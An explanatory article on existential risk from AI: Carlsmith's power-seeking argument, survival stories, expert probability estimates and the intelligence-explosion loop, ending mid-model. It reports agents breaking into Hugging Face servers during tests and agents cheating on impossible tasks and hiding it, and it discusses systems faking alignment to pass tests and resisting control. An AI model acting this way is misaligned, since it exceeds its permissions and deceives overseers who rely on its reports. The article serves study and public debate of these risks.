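# Loss of control over superintelligence as an existential risk, and AI's effect on other catastrophic risks

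## What is claimed, and the terms it rests on

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. The best-known argument for taking it seriously goes roughly like this. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost every kind of mental work. People dominate other species because of their intelligence, so systems much more intelligent than people might come to dominate people. Nobody yet has a reliable way to give such a system goals that suit humanity. If it had other goals, and people could neither correct it nor switch it off, it would control what happened next, and people might not survive.

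A separate argument concerns AI that does exactly what its users ask. Such systems could speed up dangerous research or teach amateurs what only specialists used to know, so that engineered pandemics and other threats emerge before anyone has prepared for them. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, and someone can accept either while rejecting the other, though public discussion often conflates them.

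### Disasters with and without recovery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the concept of existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper distinguishes "endurable" disasters, which may destroy a great deal but leave people able to recover or cope, from "terminal" ones, which kill their victims or cripple them permanently. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines an existential risk as one that could prematurely wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". An existential catastrophe is the realisation of such a risk, and an asteroid impact that killed everyone would be a clear case. Bostrom also includes futures in which people survive but never achieve much of their potential, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation.

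A global catastrophic risk is more loosely defined as a risk of serious harm to people worldwide, from which humanity might still recover. The 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 3 to 6% of the world's population, clearly qualifies. The Black Death is harder to classify because it never reached the Americas, though it may have killed a larger share of the world's population, a tenth of all people then alive.

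If a pandemic killed 90% of people, about 800 million would remain, roughly the world's population in the middle of the eighteenth century. If they rebuilt, the pandemic would be by far the worst event in history, but not an existential catastrophe. This can sound callous. The reasoning comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He saw a larger gap between the two wars than between peace and the first war, contrary to most people, because only total extinction removes everything that could have come afterwards. Bostrom roughly estimates that loss at 10^16 lives (ten million billion) at least, based on a billion people living at any one time over the billion years for which Earth may stay habitable. The estimate gives a life in the distant future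 the same weight as a life today, an assumption many philosophers dispute. Even without that assumption, extinction differs from the pandemic because it leaves nobody to rebuild.

The 90% pandemic is a borderline case because nobody could tell at the time whether recovery would follow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, raise the same difficulty with the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. It is odd to call this an existential catastrophe if people later escape, since nothing permanent happened, but it is also odd not to, since people have the same reasons to prevent such a regime as to prevent a permanent one. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of every possible future weighted by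 its probability. To use invented numbers, if the regime cuts the chance of a good future from 80% to 2%, the catastrophe happens on the day it takes power, and the later loss of the remaining 2% would be another one. A plague that cut the chance from 80% to 76% would not qualify, however many people it killed.

Pielke (2024) points out in *Global Existential Risks* that the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, as the potential for human extinction only. An inescapable world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the Act's. Before comparing two estimates of "existential risk", readers therefore need to check whether both include catastrophes that humanity survives.

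Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life of any kind. By that definition, machines that replaced people might count as humanity's continuation, and whether their takeover was a catastrophe would depend on what they did afterwards. Most participants in the debate use the word in its ordinary sense and consider the end of human beings a catastrophe in itself.

### Superintelligence, agents and misalignment

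A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that far outperforms people at almost every cognitive task. In CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, gives the clear example of a massive cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all 8 billion people. Google's AlphaZero taught itself Go in 2017 and passed human ability within hours, but it is clearly not a superintelligence because it could only play a few board games. A borderline case would be a hundred thousand copies of a system no cleverer than a good engineer, working day and night and sharing whatever any of them learns. The group might be superhuman even though no single copy is, and people could find it just as hard to control.

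An AI agent pursues goals by planning and acting over many steps. The OpenAI systems that broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 are a clear case, because they pursued a goal through a long series of actions on real computers. A chatbot that runs three web searches before answering a question is a borderline case. A system is more of an agent the more steps it takes without human involvement and the more of the world it can affect.

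A misaligned system is one whose goals or behaviour differ from what its developers or users intend. In the same tests, for example, OpenAI had set some tasks that no agent could complete honestly, and some of the agents cheated and then tried to hide it. The definition is harder to apply when developers and users want different things. A chatbot that helps a would-be poisoner does what its user intends and the opposite of what its developer intends, so whether to call it misaligned or merely misused is largely a matter of taste. The phrase "going rogue", common in the press, is looser than either term. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) explains it as acting beyond the assigned task, which would include tidying a folder without being asked.

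People use "control" in several senses. Here, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. A superintelligence that had copied itself across the world's computers and blocked every attempt to remove it would be a clear case. The Hugging Face attack is a borderline case. OpenAI realised only afterwards what its agents had done, so for a time nobody was in control of them, but the company then regained control.

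### Which systems each danger requires

"AI" refers to many technologies that have little in common beyond running on computers. Melanie Mitchell, a Santa Fe Institute professor who thinks today's systems are nowhere near general human ability, told CBS News that AI's successes already include new approaches to weather forecasting and drug design. People who worry about AI seizing power are not worried about weather models. The table sorts four kinds of AI system by the danger they could contribute to.

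| Kind of system | Loss of control | Other dangers sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecaster | No: it produces a forecast and acts on nothing | No obvious route |
| Protein-design tool | No: it proposes molecules and people decide what to make | Yes, if a design helps someone make a toxin or a pathogen |
| Chatbot that explains laboratory methods | Hardly, as long as it can only talk | Yes: know-how reaches people who lacked it |
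| General agent | Yes, if it is capable enough to resist correction | Yes: it can do the research itself |

Loss of control requires a single system that is both highly capable and pursues goals. People would switch off an agent with bad goals but modest ability, and a highly capable tool with no goals would do nothing until queried. AI can hasten other dangers without being superintelligent or misaligned, as long as it is good at research or at instructing people. So a proof that superintelligence is impossible would remove most of the worry about control but little of the worry about pandemics. A method for making AI perfectly obedient would do much the same, since an obedient system would also obey a terrorist. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a general version of this concern. It holds that some attainable level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless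 society becomes far better able to prevent it.

ABC News similarly divides doomsday scenarios into those where a self-improving superintelligence controls people and those where a rogue state or criminals use AI. The second category is too narrow, because a well-meaning laboratory that uses AI to study dangerous viruses and accidentally releases one also raises the risk of catastrophe.

Pathogens feature in both loss of control and human misuse of AI, which is one reason people confuse the two dangers. In Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes an out-of-control AI that uses robots to make and spread new pathogens. In misuse, a person makes the decision and AI supplies the skill. Russell considers misuse the greater risk for the next year or two. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported that it had blocked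 attempts to use its systems for research that could have led to biological weapons. The report is some evidence of intent, but it does not settle how close the people behind those attempts would have come to a weapon with Claude's help.

### From Turing to September 2026

People worried about losing control to machines before AI existed. Samuel Butler, an English novelist, wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Alan Turing, who helped found computer science, argued in 1951 that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. By the end of that decade, the mathematician Norbert Wiener had warned that people might be unable to stop machines from pursuing their own objectives.

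In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good added the step on which much of the argument still depends. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He found it curious that hardly anybody outside science fiction made this point. Neither he nor his contemporaries called for action on it.

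That changed around the turn of the century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded an institute in 2000 to build superintelligence, but came to believe that doing so would probably lead to disaster and turned the institute towards preventing it. Bostrom developed the academic framework in his papers on existential risk and then in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the argument widely known. Most researchers still saw it as a question for a later generation. Then large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, improved faster than many of them had expected. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that he had cut his estimate of the time to general-purpose AI from between 20 and 50 years to 20 years or less.

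In May of that year the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the day. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and notes that no leader of Meta had signed. Critics suspected that the statement was a publicity exercise, or an attempt by large companies to shape their own regulation. Human Rights Watch and others wanted scientists to concentrate on harms that AI was already causing.

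The statement's brevity won it many signatures but also limits what it can prove. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, so people who feared AI-designed viruses and people who feared superintelligence could both sign it. It is good evidence that many leading experts took the possibility of extinction seriously, but it offers little support for any particular route to extinction. A more specific 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe.

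The latest round of warnings began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives his time at Anthropic as three years, but he had spent three years at the two companies together and only four months at Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above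 10%. Four days after Coxon's posts, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the industry should slow down.

Sceptics think such warnings make the product look impressive, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This criticism is weak against Coxon, who told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. It is stronger against the companies, though a firm can profit from a warning that is also true. Coxon's own account gives a better reason for caution. According to Mint, he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but he feared what the pressure to win would do later. His testimony, like Hubinger's, shows what some of the people closest to the work believe, but whether they are right depends on the argument itself.

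### What the claim does not include

The claim does not require AI to be conscious. Good's definition mentions intellectual activities but not feelings, and AlphaZero wins at Go whether or not it has experiences. If AI systems had experiences, that would raise questions about how people should treat them, but it would not by itself make them more or less likely to take over.

The claim does not require AI to hate anyone. In Russell's scenario, the system acts because people are obstructing its goals. Humans have wiped out many species by clearing land for crops, generally without ill will toward the animals.

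Few people who make the claim believe that today's systems could end humanity. Russell told AFP, in the report that Prothom Alo carried, that existential fears do not concern current AI. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, and the Center for AI Safety wrote in 2023 of "advanced, future AI systems". The break-ins of July 2026 do not overturn this view. Agents entered computers without permission, but they did so in tests where, as some observers noted, people had switched off some of the safeguards. Experts disagree about how soon that could change. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told CBS News that AI would need years, if not decades, to match the full range of human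 skills.

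## The argument premise by premise, and the probabilities put on it

People who warn about AI usually combine several claims, which makes it hard to see what would have to be false for them to be wrong. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working on existential risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, separated the claims in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021. He put a probability on each of six premises and multiplied them to get an overall probability of about 5%. Other people divide the argument differently or refuse to divide it, and the choice affects both the final number and what a sceptic has to show.

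### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI agents with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. An APS system doesn't have to be superintelligent, and it can be worse than humans at many other tasks.

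All six premises have a deadline of 2070, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true. The labels come from another philosopher, David Thorstad, who restates the argument to criticise it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

1. Possibility: it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Incentives: there will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty: it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to release.
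4. Power-seeking: some released systems will seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. Disempowerment: this will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each figure is a conditional probability. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, for example, is his estimate of the chance of a takeover if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the first five figures gives his overall estimate, as of 2021, of a 5.4% chance of a takeover.

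| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Running product | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% | Collections of specialised systems may do the work without planning or awareness |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | Testing and training may remove most visible power-seeking |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 13.5% | Smaller accidents may come first and prompt a response |
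| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | The world may act once the damage is this large |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | The systems that took over might partly share human values |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment lower the total most, each cutting it by more than half. Carlsmith expects perfect alignment to be very hard, because developers using current methods select systems that perform well in tests and do not directly control or understand their objectives. He is much less sure that companies would release misaligned systems. Tests should expose many of them, and lawsuits, regulation and fear for their own safety give executives reasons to hold back. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being released and nobody caught it. Companies might also release a system they had doubts about because it was very profitable or because a rival would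 otherwise release one first.

On disempowerment, he argues that AI failures could do a trillion dollars of damage without coming close to ending human rule. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and by one estimate he cites, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. He still thinks a world with trillion-dollar AI failures would be in serious trouble.

### How easily the total moves

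It makes sense to vary alignment difficulty and power-seeking together because, as Thorstad points out, the leading arguments for both appeal to instrumental convergence. This is the claim that many different agents will pursue certain means, such as survival and resources, because these serve most final goals. Someone who finds the claim compelling might raise alignment difficulty from 40% to 80% and power-seeking from 65% to 90%. With the other four figures unchanged, the total becomes 14%. Thorstad argues that nobody has shown that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and a reader who agrees might choose 10% and 20%, which gives 0.4%. This one disagreement changes the total about 36-fold.

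When Carlsmith tested his own figures by giving the premises low and high probabilities, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. Faster AI progress alone can't explain the whole increase, because his other 2021 figures would give only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or about routes to disaster outside the six. Similarly, someone who looks at the agents of 2026 and concludes that powerful AI is certain, but keeps his other 2021 figures, would go only from 5% to about 10%. To go much higher, they would also have to be more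 pessimistic than he was about alignment or about people's ability to respond.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the product is also a lower bound. It leaves out the possibility that somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or that a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. That allowance does not cover disasters without any power-seeking. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes one in which smaller harms from AI slowly weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. A low estimate for power-seeking does not imply that this risk is low.

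### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false. They describe four main ways this could happen, which they call survival stories, and raise a difficulty for each.

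- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough. The difficulty is that capabilities have risen quickly, money and talent continue to pour in, and millions of systems of merely human ability might be dangerous enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. Every country would have to agree, although each would gain by carrying on while the others stopped.
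- Alignment: powerful systems have goals that leave people alone. The difficulty is that people and AI systems may want the same resources, and people plan to keep AI systems under control, which the systems may resist.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems. Human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail, and over a long enough period even rare failures add up.

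A sceptic can answer Carlsmith by picking one premise and calling it speculative. Cappelen and colleagues want the sceptic to say which survival story will come true and how likely it is, since survival stories can be speculative too, such as a worldwide ban that lasts for thousands of years. This demand is fair, and it exposes people who are confident of survival without a reason. But it shifts the burden of proof less than it seems to, because each survival story is close to the denial of one or two of Carlsmith's premises, and the sceptic still needs only one story to be true.

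The arithmetic also has the same form. Destruction requires all four layers of safety to fail, so its probability is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. Someone who gives every layer a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10% chance of working gets 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each 90% gets 0.01%. Someone who trusts alignment most, and gives 10% to a technical plateau, 20% to a ban, 50% to alignment and 40% to oversight, gets 21.6%.

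The optimist's figure for destruction is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's. (The preprint misstates this as a 6,561-fold difference over survival, but the optimist's 99.99% chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's 34%.) Cappelen and colleagues infer that modest disagreements about single layers produce enormous ones about the total. They also conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. If a plateau of either kind is 80% likely, keeping the total below 5% requires more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will work. They regard this as a strong commitment, given the difficulties they raise, but a sceptic may not. Someone who is 90% confident of a plateau, and 90% confident that alignment or oversight will work if there is none, gets 1%. Dividing survival into four stories doesn't show that those numbers are unreasonable, so the case for 5% depends on the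 objections to each story.

Their 5% is also not comparable to Carlsmith's, because his covers the period to 2070 and theirs covers the next few thousand years, over which small dangers accumulate. A 0.1% annual risk adds up to an 86% chance of disaster over 2,000 years, so a person could consistently think the danger low this century and high in the long run. The two also disagree about which outcomes count as a disaster. Cappelen and colleagues count a world where AI holds political power but people run their own private lives as survival, whereas Carlsmith's argument puts a 95% probability on the permanent loss of human power being a catastrophe.

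Distinguishing the survival stories is useful in practice because each supports different actions. Someone who trusts alignment might want to treat AI systems well so that they have less reason to compete with people, whereas someone who trusts oversight would spend the money on monitoring. In one hypothetical example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. The authors suggest that people who hope for a ban on AI research should prepare to use accidents and near-accidents to win one. They do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing them saves lives.

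### Catastrophe as the default

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the case more bluntly in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises them as arguing that AI has no ceiling at human level, that the goals developers specify in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a neural network they have grown rather than designed. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, similarly argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. MIRI concludes that human extinction is "the expected outcome" if researchers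 build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent it.

Under Carlsmith's scheme, someone who has no idea whether alignment is hard might put that premise at 50%, which lowers the total probability. But in MIRI's version of the argument, not knowing how to align a superintelligence is itself the problem, so uncertainty about the method does not reduce the danger. The sceptic has to give a positive reason to think that present methods would work on a superintelligence or that better ones will arrive in time, and the second claim needs some evidence of progress. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reported that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who has admitted that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, also wrote that it was "not clearly on track to" solve the problem.

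MIRI's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so a person could accept it and still give a low overall forecast, for example because they expect nobody to build superintelligence for a century. Comparing the claim with Carlsmith's figures means assuming his first two premises, that people can build powerful agents and have strong reasons to do so. His remaining four premises then give 9.9%, while MIRI's "expected outcome" presumably means more than 50%. Some of the gap comes from different conditions, because a superintelligence is more dangerous than an APS system and Carlsmith allowed for decades of progress in alignment. The rest is disagreement about whether people would notice a bad system in time and stop it.

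### Do many stages make the total too low?

Yudkowsky thinks people commit what he calls the "multiple stage fallacy" with arguments like Carlsmith's. He argues that any claim, even a true one, will look improbable if it is broken into enough stages.

Part of the problem is that people are reluctant to give very high probabilities. Suppose six premises are all true, but a cautious person gives each one only 90%. Multiplying these gives a 53% probability that all six are true. With twelve premises, the result is 28%, even if those are all true too.

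People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true when they estimate a later one. In an invented example, alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. A person who considers the steps separately will put each at 50% and multiply them to get 12.5%. The correct answer is 36.5%, because once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, which makes the later steps more likely. If the first two steps have happened, the third has an 89% chance.

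Carlsmith knew of both problems and tried a shorter version of his argument with three premises. He put 65% on powerful agents being possible, 35% on aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones, and 20% on the released systems disempowering people catastrophically, which again comes to about 5%. The match is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't distort the estimate, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six and deliberately made the versions consistent. An independent test would need different people to estimate each version without having seen the other. The choice of how many premises to use is also partly a matter of taste. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, covers similar ground but includes a separate claim that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

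In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Rob Bensinger pointed out that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed to him far too confident. Restating the number this way is a useful check on one's intuitions, but it doesn't show that 5% is wrong. Most detailed stories about the next fifty years deserve a low probability, because there are many of them and they cannot all come true. Carlsmith worried that his estimate might be too high, because his scenario struck him as "a very specific way things could go" and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

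Eli Lifland raised a deeper objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, but one could instead list what has to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland thinks Carlsmith's choice biases readers towards low estimates. Soares has similarly objected that there are many separate ways to fail. If safety required four things to go right, and each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, humanity would have a 41% chance of reaching it. Either outcome tends to look unlikely when it is described as needing several conditions to hold. It therefore makes sense to estimate the risk both ways and compare the answers. If they disagree, at least one set of figures is wrong, and the comparison may show which.

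In the same discussion, Carlsmith replies that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires. In MIRI's argument, even if someone builds a superintelligence with present methods, extinction still requires it to pursue goals, the goals to be wrong, and the wrong goals to be lethal. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is 73%. At 80% each it is 51%, and at 70% it is 34%, so extinction is no longer the expected outcome. Extinction therefore remains the expected outcome if there is some doubt about every step, but not if there is a great deal. A reader might easily miss this when the argument is told as a story in which each event leads naturally to the next.

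Both objections therefore have some force. Merging premises that people accept for the same reason reduces the bias from many stages. For example, anyone who accepts both alignment difficulty and power-seeking because of instrumental convergence can treat them as one premise. Asking for a probability at each step helps correct for the persuasiveness of a single story. Neither remedy removes the large disagreements about alignment and human response, which have more to do with the evidence than with how people arrange it.

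### What people estimate

Individual estimates attract more attention than these arguments, and several appeared in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate, according to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*.

Geoffrey Hinton gave his figure in reply to a question about Hubinger's. On 9 September the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire asked him whether he, too, put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). Hinton answered that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". Newspapers then presented the two figures as independent estimates, although the question put to Hinton already contained the number. However, he had used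 the same figure before, first in 2023, according to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (roughly, "Hinton hits back at Jensen Huang"), an October 2026 report by the Chinese technology site DoNews on an interview he gave to the Guardian.

His other statements have varied. MIRI quotes him as giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the "existential threat" was more than 50%. In the Guardian interview he gave 10 to 20% over the coming decades. Some of the variation may come from the wording, because an existential threat can include outcomes that people survive, and a figure without a deadline should be higher than one for the next ten years. Even so, his figures differ by a factor of five, so it is hard to treat any of them as a measurement.

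| Who and when | What would happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, April 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, May 2022 | The same | 2070 | More than 10% |
| Hinton, April 2024 (MIRI) | "The existential threat" | No date | More than 50% |
| Cappelen and colleagues, 2025 | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | A few thousand years | At least about 5% |
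| Hubinger, September 2026 (Outlook India) | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 (NDTV Profit) | AI kills all humans | Ten years, in the question | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Hinton, October 2026 (DoNews) | Human extinction | Coming decades | 10 to 20% |

Hubinger's 10% implies a much higher annual risk than Carlsmith's revised 10%, because it covers ten years rather than the period from 2022 to 2070. Spread evenly, Hubinger's figure is about 1% a year and Carlsmith's about 0.2%. This is a crude comparison, since nobody thinks the danger is the same every year. Hubinger's event is also narrower, because Carlsmith's includes catastrophes that leave people alive.

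Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Because he has long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe, outsiders can learn more from his warning than from another by Yudkowsky. But the warning doesn't include a probability, so "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%.

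These people are not a representative sample. Journalists quoted them because they had sounded an alarm, and researchers who find the subject worrying are more likely to work on it. Carlsmith acknowledges that the people he talked to most about the risk were his friends and colleagues, who were "heavily" selected for being concerned about it. Surveys avoid some of this selection by asking a wider range of AI researchers. Thorstad, a critic of the argument, observes that many respondents to surveys since 2016 have expressed sympathy for claims of existential risk. The worry therefore extends beyond a few famous people. But sympathy in a survey is weaker than a considered estimate, and people who build AI have no special record of predicting its effects on the world.

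### Whether the numbers can guide policy

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks people should disregard Hinton's number. According to DoNews, he said in September 2026 that it rested on neither science nor research, and that coming from a scientist did not make it scientific. Huang has a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, but the merit of his objection doesn't depend on who makes it. Weather forecasters can check their 10% forecasts by counting how often it rains on those days, but nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way. There are no earlier superintelligences to count, and nobody would be left to correct the forecast if the disaster happened.

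Hinton largely agrees about the method. In his reply he denied that he was predicting anything. He wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, and he compared it to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. Carlsmith defends numbers on similar grounds. Two people who both say "significant risk" can believe they agree when one means 1% and the other 30%. Figures for each premise show them where they differ.

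This is a good defence of stating numbers, but it does not make them accurate, and Hinton sometimes draws stronger conclusions from them than they support. He told the BBC that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. If nobody knows how to estimate the risk, it is hard to see what rules out 1%, which is where Carlsmith's low-end figures lead. The car comparison has a similar weakness. Unlike people estimating AI risk, carmakers can run tests and count how often a car rolls over, so a driver who hears "10%" has good reason to believe it.

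How much this matters depends on the decision. Requiring outside experts to test a powerful system before its release is a small burden compared with human extinction, and would be sensible whether the risk is 1% or 40%. A worldwide ban on more powerful AI would mean giving up a great deal, including any medicines that such AI might have discovered, and reasonable people might support it at 40% and oppose it at 1%. The estimates are therefore least helpful for decisions that require the largest sacrifices. This doesn't justify doing nothing, because a government that ignores the estimates is still acting as though the risk were small, and it has no better evidence for that.

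Carlsmith's method can be more useful to governments than his total. Cappelen and colleagues remark that decision-makers may need the probability of disaster under each safety strategy more than the overall probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the premises makes these strategies easier to compare. If a research programme halved the 40% for alignment difficulty and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. Someone who started at 30% would end at 15%, so people who disagree about the size of the risk could still agree that the programme halves it. The assumption that nothing else changes is hard to satisfy, because better safety tests might also persuade companies to release more powerful systems, making one premise less likely but another more likely.

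## Could AI become superintelligent, and how fast?

Most of the ways people might avoid losing control take time. Engineers have to notice that a system misbehaves, work out why and find a fix, and governments may have to agree to require it. Suppose all this takes two years. At today's pace, the systems that need the fix would then be two years more advanced than the ones in which engineers found the problem. If AI progress ran ten times faster, they would be the equivalent of twenty years more advanced, and the fix might no longer work. Faster progress therefore affects two of Carlsmith's premises, because it gives companies less time to solve alignment before they release a powerful system and gives everyone less time to respond if they fail.

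In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives further reasons to worry about speed. Bigger jumps between successive models would give people fewer chances to learn from systems of intermediate power. A single misaligned system that helped build its successors could corrupt all of them. A company a few months ahead of its rivals could also have a far larger advantage than the same head start gives today.

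### From AI research to better AI

The main reason to expect AI to improve quickly is that it might do AI research itself. A company trains a model that can handle part of its researchers' work, such as writing code or running experiments. It runs many copies on its existing chips, which adds to the research its staff can do. This research produces better training methods, or ways to run the same model on less computing power. With these, the company builds a more capable model or runs more copies, which it uses in the next round of research.

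This loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, so it does not require a program that rewrites its own code. The paper also warns that AI's growing share of the work does not prove that the process sustains itself.

An intelligence explosion might not follow once a machine can design better machines, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some ability scale, the successor designs one that scores 5 points higher still, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) identifies two things that could prevent an explosion. Ideas may get harder to find, or self-improvement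 may stall for lack of something AI cannot supply, such as data or computing power. Good gave a reason to expect machines to keep improving their successors, but whether that process speeds up or fizzles out depends on how large each effect is.

### A simple model of the loop

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of chips can do in a month, and let R be the total research to date. The simplest model is S = R^r, where r is the return on research. Doubling the total research doubles the software level if r is 1, and more than doubles it if r is higher. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so that R grows at a rate proportional to S.

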